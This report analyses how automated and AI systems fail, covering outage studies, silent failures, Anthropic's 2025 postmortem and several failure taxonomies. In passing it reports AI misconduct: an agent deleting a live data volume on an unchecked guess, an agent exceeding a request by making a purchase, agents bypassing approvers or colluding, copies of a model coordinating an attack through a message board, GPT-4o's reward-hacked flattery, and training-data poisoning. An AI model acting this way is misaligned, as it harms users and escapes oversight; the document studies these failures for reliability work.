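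They also studied serious incidents in more detail, leaving out false alarms. Of these, 49.8% involved slow or unavailable services, 35.7% involved failures to deploy models or other resources, and only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as a poor answer or a faulty content filter. They attributed every incident to infrastructure, configuration, code bugs, customers' misuse or operators' errors, with no category for a model that learned the wrong thing. This may be reasonable for engineers who mostly host models and keep them running, but it means the study can't show how often such a fault occurred.

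### How long silent failures last

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, 97 from public reports on open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company records. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while its health checks passed. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

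One company's system searched for documents relevant to a user's question and passed them to a language model, which wrote an answer. To compare documents with questions, the system converted both into lists of numbers. A scheduled job switched the documents to a new conversion method, but the system still used the old one for questions. The average similarity between a question and the documents found for it fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search still returned the usual number of documents. The model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days, until a user complained.

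A simple check on the similarity score could have caught this. Paul and Nandy built a test system that required a minimum score of 0.62 and checked that the answer agreed with the documents. When they deliberately introduced faults, such checks caught 73% of silent failures. That figure comes from one test system and faults they chose, so it may not apply elsewhere.

The true average detection delay may be longer than reported, because Paul and Nandy included only incidents that visibly affected users or alerted an engineer, which leaves out silent failures that nobody has found. They also had no comparison group of conventional systems, so their study shows that silent failures last longer than crashes, but not that learned systems have more silent failures than conventional ones.

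One of Paul and Nandy's examples also appears to be numerically impossible. A threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programming languages, which made a test for exact equality fail and removed 23% of the results. But both languages normally store such numbers in a 64-bit format, which can only distinguish values near 0.85 that are about 0.00000000000000011 apart. The supposed change is roughly a tenth of that, so both versions are stored as the same number and the test should pass. It could fail if the program compared the numbers as text, but they attribute the problem to lost numerical precision. This does not invalidate the other 149 incidents, but it is a reason to treat the precise figures cautiously until someone checks the underlying reports.

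### Ordinary bugs that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to the software that runs the model.

| Fault | What it did | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Gave short conversations to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | New routing rules from 4 September |
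| Wrong server settings | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, from 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Fault in the choice of words | Sometimes removed the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, from 25 or 26 August | Rollback from 4 September, then a more exact method |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed traffic among servers that accidentally sent more short conversations to the wrong ones. Two days later, in the worst hour, the error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first,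 so some people had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

The fault in word choice had a longer history. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic splits this calculation across many chips. Because some steps used more precise numbers than others, the chips could get different results for which token was most likely, and the system sometimes dropped that token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate defect in the fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method returned completely wrong results for some combinations of settings and requests.

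A software fault can look like a bad model. Suppose Claude gives "Paris" a 90% probability as the next word, "Lyon" 6% and all other words 4%. If a bug in the software drops "Paris", the chance of "Lyon" rises to 6/10, or 60%. The user may then get a fluent sentence with the wrong city and no error message, even though the model strongly favoured the right answer.

Anthropic had tested its changes on benchmarks and small groups of users, but the tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect in an average error rate. Suppose Claude normally gets 20% of test questions wrong, and a fault doubles that rate for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall error rate rises to 20.16%, and engineers would need to grade about a million answers from each version to detect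 the change reliably. If it affects 16% of requests, the overall rate rises to 23.2%, and about 2,600 answers from each version would be enough.

The faults were also hard to investigate. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The word-choice fault changed depending on whether debugging tools were running. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. These checks could catch a routing error that a test of the model alone would miss.

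### Are learned systems any stranger than other large systems?

Some reliability engineers think the differences between learned systems and conventional software are easy to exaggerate. McGlohon, who worked on machine-learning systems at Google, concluded that these systems are weird, "but no more than other systems we deal with". *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021) described a machine-learning platform as "(Almost) Just another distributed system" that needs the usual monitoring, testing and capacity planning.

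Anthropic's bugs, the Google and Microsoft studies, and the make-up of the software all support this view. Sculley and colleagues estimate that at most 5% of the code in a mature system may be machine learning, with the rest moving data in and out. The disasters they cite as warnings include Knight Capital's, which involved no learned model.

An ordinary cause can be unusually hard to diagnose in a learned system. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes a fictional online yarn shop whose recommendations become "weird" while its sales fall. The model is working, but warm weather has made customers want lighter yarn and the main supplier has run out, so the model recommends whatever is left. The engineers discover this only after talking to several departments and comparing 100,000 recent searches with 100,000 from a month earlier. Underwood concludes that many incidents first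 come to light in public because model quality is hard to monitor.

In their later article, Murphy and Underwood write that engineers can't easily reuse the standard methods for checking, releasing and repairing software. This need not contradict Underwood's earlier view. Learned systems often break for familiar reasons, but the symptoms can be harder to recognise and the fix less obvious.

The claim that learned systems are no stranger than other systems is least convincing when the model itself is the problem. During the GPT-4o episode, an engineer could have found every server healthy and every request answered while the model was giving users flattering answers. A predictive policing program can send all patrols to one district without causing an outage. Outage reviews will mostly miss failures like these, so the low share of machine-learning causes in those reviews can't show that such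 failures are rare. Huyen expects that share to rise as companies get better at preventing ordinary software faults.

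## What the cases share, and how published taxonomies sort them

Outage reviews mostly record what broke. To compare failures as different as a trading loss and a flattering chatbot, it also helps to know what made each one spread, what hid it and what stopped it. The table lists the cases roughly by how long they lasted. A feature counts as necessary if, without it, the failure would probably have stayed small or not happened.

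| Case | Trigger | What spread it | What hid it | What stopped it | Necessary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, nine seconds | Mismatched login details in a test environment | A token with access to live data | A guess that the agent never checked | Nothing, though the host later recovered the data | Data-driven, full automation |
| Flash Crash, about half an hour | A very large sell order | Programs reacting to one another's trades | Every program followed its instructions | For futures, a five-second pause | Data-driven, full automation |
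| Knight Capital, 45 minutes | One server without the new code | Thousands of orders a minute | Warning emails that nobody read | Staff intervention | Full automation |
| Cloudflare, about three hours | A change to database permissions | A file that went to every machine | Brief recoveries that suggested an attack | An earlier copy of the file | Data-driven, full automation |
| Waymo, several hours | A power cut | Many cars asking the same workers for help | Success in smaller power cuts | Suspension of the service | Full automation of the driving |
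| Microsoft 365, 24 hours | An old defect under unusual load | Automatic rerouting to servers with the same defect | Three months of normal running | Traffic limits and the earlier code | Full automation |
| GPT-4o, up to five days | Training partly on users' ratings | One model for all users | Good test results and satisfied users | The earlier model | Adaptive, data-driven |
| OpenAI's agents, 12 days before OpenAI linked the breaches | A message board between isolated agents | Messages among copies of one model | Separate investigations at two companies | Tighter isolation, after the attack | Data-driven, full automation |
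| Robodebt, about four years | A rule that averaged annual income | Automatic debt notices | Debts that looked like savings | A court case | Data-driven, full automation |
| Predictive policing, in simulation | Uneven police records | Patrols that create new records | Records that were individually accurate | A correction for how often officers visit | Adaptive, data-driven |

Job screening is missing because no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Amazon's Kiro outage is missing because there are conflicting accounts of its cause.

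Eight of the ten failures required full automation, and only two required adaptation, or three if Cloudflare's constantly refreshed file counts as adaptation. These cases attracted investigators and journalists, so the counts don't show how often each feature causes failures. People wrote all the rules behind the Microsoft, Knight and Robodebt failures, so a failure can reach this scale without a learned model.

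Safeguards contributed to half of the failures. Microsoft's rerouting overloaded healthy servers, Cloudflare's memory limit led to the crash, trading firms' safety pauses removed buyers from a falling market, Waymo's confirmation requests created the queue, and ministers used the Ombudsman's report to defend Robodebt. This fits Perrow's warning that safety devices bring new interactions. But it's not a good reason to remove safeguards, since rerouting normally keeps Microsoft's services running and a pause ended the fall in futures prices.

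### Minutes and years

Knight lost about US$10.2 million a minute. Robodebt's false claims averaged about A$1.2 million a day over four years but came to a much larger total. Knight bore its own losses, while benefit recipients bore those from Robodebt, and how long each failure lasted seems to have depended more on this difference than on the system's speed.

Fast failures need barriers that are already in place, such as a trading limit or an undo window. Slow failures leave plenty of time to act, but the evidence has to reach someone who can and will use it. Robodebt could have had a slow version of a circuit breaker, in which an outside body checked 50 random debts against payslips and halted the scheme if more than 5% were false. Even if only a fifth of all debts were false, this check would have had a 99.9% chance of halting the scheme.

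### What each taxonomy sorts on

Several research groups have published taxonomies of failures in AI systems. They are hard to compare because each one sorts on something different.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides failures by whether anyone attacked the system. It lists 11 intentional modes, such as poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. In one experiment it cites, making 8% of the training records malicious changed the recommended dose of a blood thinner by about 75% for half of the patients. In seven of the 11 modes, the attacker uses the system much as a customer would, without breaking into anything, which matters for laws that depend on unauthorised access. The six unintentional modes include reward hacking, in which the stated reward differs from what the designers wanted. GPT-4o's flattery fits that description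 well.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a separate taxonomy for AI agents in 2025. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the team derived its failure modes from threat models, not incidents, and classified them by their effect on safe operation. One failure mode is bypassing the person who is supposed to approve an action. Threat modeling can identify failures before they harm anyone, but it provides no evidence that they happen.

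Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that debates about AI ethics often assume that the products work. If a product does not work, they say, there are no benefits to weigh against its harms. They studied 283 cases from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents involving AI and automation, and sorted them into four classes:

- impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face
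- engineering failures, including poor design, poor implementation and missing safety features
- failures after deployment, such as unexpected uses or conditions
- communication failures, in which a seller overstates or misrepresents what a product can do

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" calls many predictive policing tools "arguably practically impossible" because accurate data on where and when crimes occur will never exist. This argument is convincing for drug possession but too strong for burglary, which victims often report. The feasibility of the task depends on whether the police want to forecast all crime or only reports of it.

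MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts failures in teams of language-model agents into 14 modes under three classes: poor specification or design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists many of the modes, such as failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and wrongly approving a faulty answer. Cemri and colleagues built the categories from traces, the logs of what agents wrote and did during a task. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they analysed more than 200 traces from seven agent frameworks and put 42% of failures in the first class, 37% in the second and 21% in the third. The full collection has 1,642 traces, labelled by a language model, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

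Such labels are less certain than the percentages suggest. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures of agent teams. All three chose the same step as the point of failure in 74% of cases, but the same set of mistake categories in only 52%. Agreement on the step can also be poor. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators could each mark several steps in a run, and 56% of the marked steps were chosen by only one annotator.

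Both studies used categories other than MAST's, so they don't measure how consistently people apply MAST. Language models can't reliably replace human annotators either. For *MASIF* (2026), which reuses 1,048 MAST traces alongside others, two people checked 45 traces and found 21 failures that the language model had missed, though only five of the 21 were found by both people.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures by the relationship between agents. Agents with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude against everyone else. The paper adds seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. A case can involve several factors. For example, the paper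 classifies price-setting algorithms at German petrol stations as collusion and assigns them more than one risk factor.

Wang and colleagues classify incidents by what the people around an agent could see, stop or undo. They screened 950 candidate incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, another public collection, and kept 695. Their 12 modes cover three stages: during the interaction, when something has gone wrong, and over time. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement on the modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

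Wang and colleagues also compared agents that involved the user at every step with agents that acted more independently. All 12 modes occurred in both groups, but in different forms. For example, a chatbot might exceed a request by changing someone's appearance when editing a photograph, while an agent exceeded a request to find cheap eggs by buying a dozen. The researchers acknowledge that the overlap is partly a result of their method, because they built the categories from a collection in which 65% of incidents involved little autonomy.

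### Three cases under five taxonomies

Cloudflare, Robodebt and the Flash Crash are a hard test for these taxonomies because none of the three cases involved a language-model agent. Microsoft's agent taxonomy therefore does not apply to them. The table gives the closest classes in the other five taxonomies.

| | Cloudflare | Robodebt | Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Unintentional, perhaps incomplete testing | None, because nothing was learned | Unintentional for the large order, intentional for the spoofing |
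| Raji and colleagues | Poor implementation, or outside the taxonomy | Impossible task, poor design and missing safety features | Unanticipated interactions |
| MAST | None, or loosely weak checking | None, or loosely weak checking | None |
| Hammond and colleagues | None | None | Destabilising dynamics, with either miscoordination or conflict |
| Wang and colleagues | None | None, though "no effective repair" describes it | None, though "no timely intervention" describes it |

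Cloudflare's outage is hard to place even in the taxonomies that cover machine learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which does not describe a crash. Raji and colleagues exclude infrastructural failures that cause harm through a product, so the outage belongs in their taxonomy only if the software around the model counts as part of the product. Classifying the outage by intent would also have misled the engineers at first, because they suspected an attack.

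Robodebt fits three classes in Raji and colleagues' taxonomy, and each suggests a different remedy. If annual totals can't show fortnightly income, the government should have abandoned the task. If the fault was using those totals when payslips existed, it should have redesigned the process. If the fault was that appeals couldn't correct the rule, it should have repaired the appeal system. All three classifications are reasonable, so choosing only one would leave out useful information.

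The Flash Crash fits both halves of Siva Kumar and colleagues' taxonomy if the trading programs count as learned systems. The company that placed the large order did not intend a crash, while Sarao deliberately misled other traders.

Overlap like this may be normal. Telukunta and colleagues divide agent failures among four levels: individual agents, groups of agents, human supervisors and the whole fleet. They report that 82% of documented failures in production involved more than one level. They applied their own framework to public reports, so the exact figure needs independent checking.

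None of the five taxonomies separates local failures from systemic ones. Raji and colleagues' class of missing safety features, for example, includes both a smoke alarm that people could accidentally switch off by waving and benefit systems without working appeals. An investigator would learn more about how far a fault can spread by looking for shared components, feedback loops and tight coupling. These mechanisms also overlap, but identifying them shows which connections could be cut.

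### Where a task record ends

A trace usually covers one run inside one organisation. At PocketOS, it would record the agent finding the token and sending the command to delete the volume. It would not show why the token could delete live data, why the deletion had no undo window, or how the deletion affected the car rental firms. Someone labelling only the trace would probably blame the agent for not checking its guess. That label would be correct but would omit two of the barriers that could have prevented the loss.

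The attack on Hugging Face crossed more boundaries. Each agent had its own sandbox and its own record, and the two companies held different parts of the evidence, so nobody could have told from a single trace that 700 agents had taken part.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) explains that the systems MAST was based on shared a workspace and a program that coordinated the agents. It proposes a taxonomy for agents that act for different people or organisations and keep private information. Some of its failure modes have no counterpart in MAST because they can arise only when agents have separate owners, private information or separate sandboxes. Whether other actions count as failures depends on whom the agents represent. For example, withholding information from another agent is a mistake when both work for the same person, but may be a duty when they represent opposite sides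 of a negotiation. Some MAST modes, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur because these agents have no shared history.

Incident reports fill only part of this gap. Wang and colleagues exclude failures that occur only among agents unless the failures affect people, and none of their 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests.

### What incident databases can support

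Incident databases record what someone noticed and reported. Wang and colleagues found that 54 of the 60 incidents in which nobody had time to intervene involved highly autonomous agents. This is consistent with the idea that such agents leave people less time to intervene, but it is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks these agents or less autonomous systems completed.

Suppose a database contains 1,000 chatbot incidents and 100 agent incidents. If people held a billion chatbot conversations and gave agents 10 million tasks, there was one reported incident per million conversations and ten per million tasks. The rate is ten times higher for agents, even though the database contains fewer agent incidents. Even that comparison would be unreliable if journalists were more likely to report one kind of failure.

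The two databases that Wang and colleagues used also overlap little. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. If the two databases had collected incidents independently, the same method would give a total of about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, of which they held 30. Both rely on media reports and so tend to include the same incidents, which means the true number is probably higher. The estimate also leaves out incidents that companies did not disclose.

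Wang and colleagues estimated how many relevant incidents their search had missed. They checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records outside their list of candidates and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, so it probably found about three quarters of the relevant incidents in the databases. None of the 23 needed a new category, which is good evidence that the categories cover reported failures fairly well, but much weaker evidence that they cover unreported ones.

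A database can also preserve an early or disputed account. Wang and colleagues use PocketOS as an example of an action that destroyed what was needed to reverse it, but Railway later recovered the data. They also state that an engineer had assigned Kiro to fix a bug, although what the engineer asked for is central to the dispute between Amazon and its critics. These problems could change which category an incident belongs in, but they don't invalidate the categories.

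Neither database records how autonomous a system was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone had to approve them, or whether people could undo the result. Adding these details would make cases easier to compare.

Databases are therefore useful for showing that a type of failure happens and for finding examples to test a design against. Raji and colleagues also drew on AIAAIC, so any agreement between their findings and those of Wang and colleagues is not fully independent.

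### Does naming a failure help to fix it?

An imperfect taxonomy could still help engineers. The most direct tests of this are in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, by Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), some of whom also created MAST. Their method, AdaMAST, uses language models to read a system's traces and list the failure modes specific to that system. They compared this list with MAST's fixed list and with ordinary written feedback.

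In one test of repair, two coding agents checked their own work before submitting a software fix. The table shows the share of 50 tasks each agent solved.

| What guided the check | SWE-agent, one run | Claude Code, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 50% | 64.0% |
| Written reflection without categories | 60% | Not tested |
| MAST | 68% | 67.3% |
| AdaMAST | 70% | 70.7% |

SWE-agent solved four more tasks with MAST than with written reflection, and one more with AdaMAST than with MAST. With a single run, either difference could easily be luck. The Claude Code results are somewhat stronger evidence because the agent did better with AdaMAST than without assistance in all three runs, though by only two percentage points in one.

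Another test used failure labels to improve the design of a system that solves Olympiad problems. The design produced with written feedback solved 87.9% of 655 new problems, compared with 89.5% for feedback based on MAST and 91.9% for AdaMAST. The 655 problems were enough to measure each design well, but the researchers ran the design search only once per method, so another search might have ranked the methods differently.

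A fixed taxonomy like MAST can also make a model's choices less accurate. When a language model had to choose the best of five attempts by an agent called Terminus 2, it chose correctly 71.2% of the time without a taxonomy, 68.5% with MAST, and 73.0% with AdaMAST. For two other agents, it did better with either taxonomy than with none.

For diagnosis, Cemri and colleagues compared a language-model panel's labels for 117 traces with those of four human experts. On the scale Wang and colleagues also used, agreement was 0.68 with AdaMAST's categories and 0.52 with the experts' own 20 categories. This comparison covered broad areas of failure, not exact modes.

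A label can be informative without identifying the cause of a failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the model GPT-OSS-120B approved a faulty result in 94% of its failed runs, but also in 50% of its successful ones. If half of all runs failed, a run with that label would still have about a 35% chance of having succeeded. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%, so the label was a much better sign of failure.

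Taxonomies have also helped with prediction in some settings. Cemri and colleagues asked a language model to predict whether an agent had solved a mathematics problem. The model was right 85% of the time when given 20 earlier runs in full, and 92.5% of the time when given only the taxonomy drawn from those runs. But when they made models check a run against every category before deciding, accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points because the models predicted failure too often. A long checklist may affect human reviewers similarly, though this experiment did not test people.

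*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that engineers could predict an agent team's likely MAST failure modes from its design alone. This is based on a few case studies, one of which did not fit any single MAST mode. Knowing the likely faults may also not be enough to remove them. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in an early version of the MAST study, clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem on their own.

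All these experiments gave agents tasks whose answers researchers could check. Testing Robodebt that way would have required obtaining the payslips first. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft added their taxonomy to its development process, so engineers who build learned systems now consider the listed threats before release. They do not report whether this reduced the number of failures, but it shows that a large company found the taxonomy usable.
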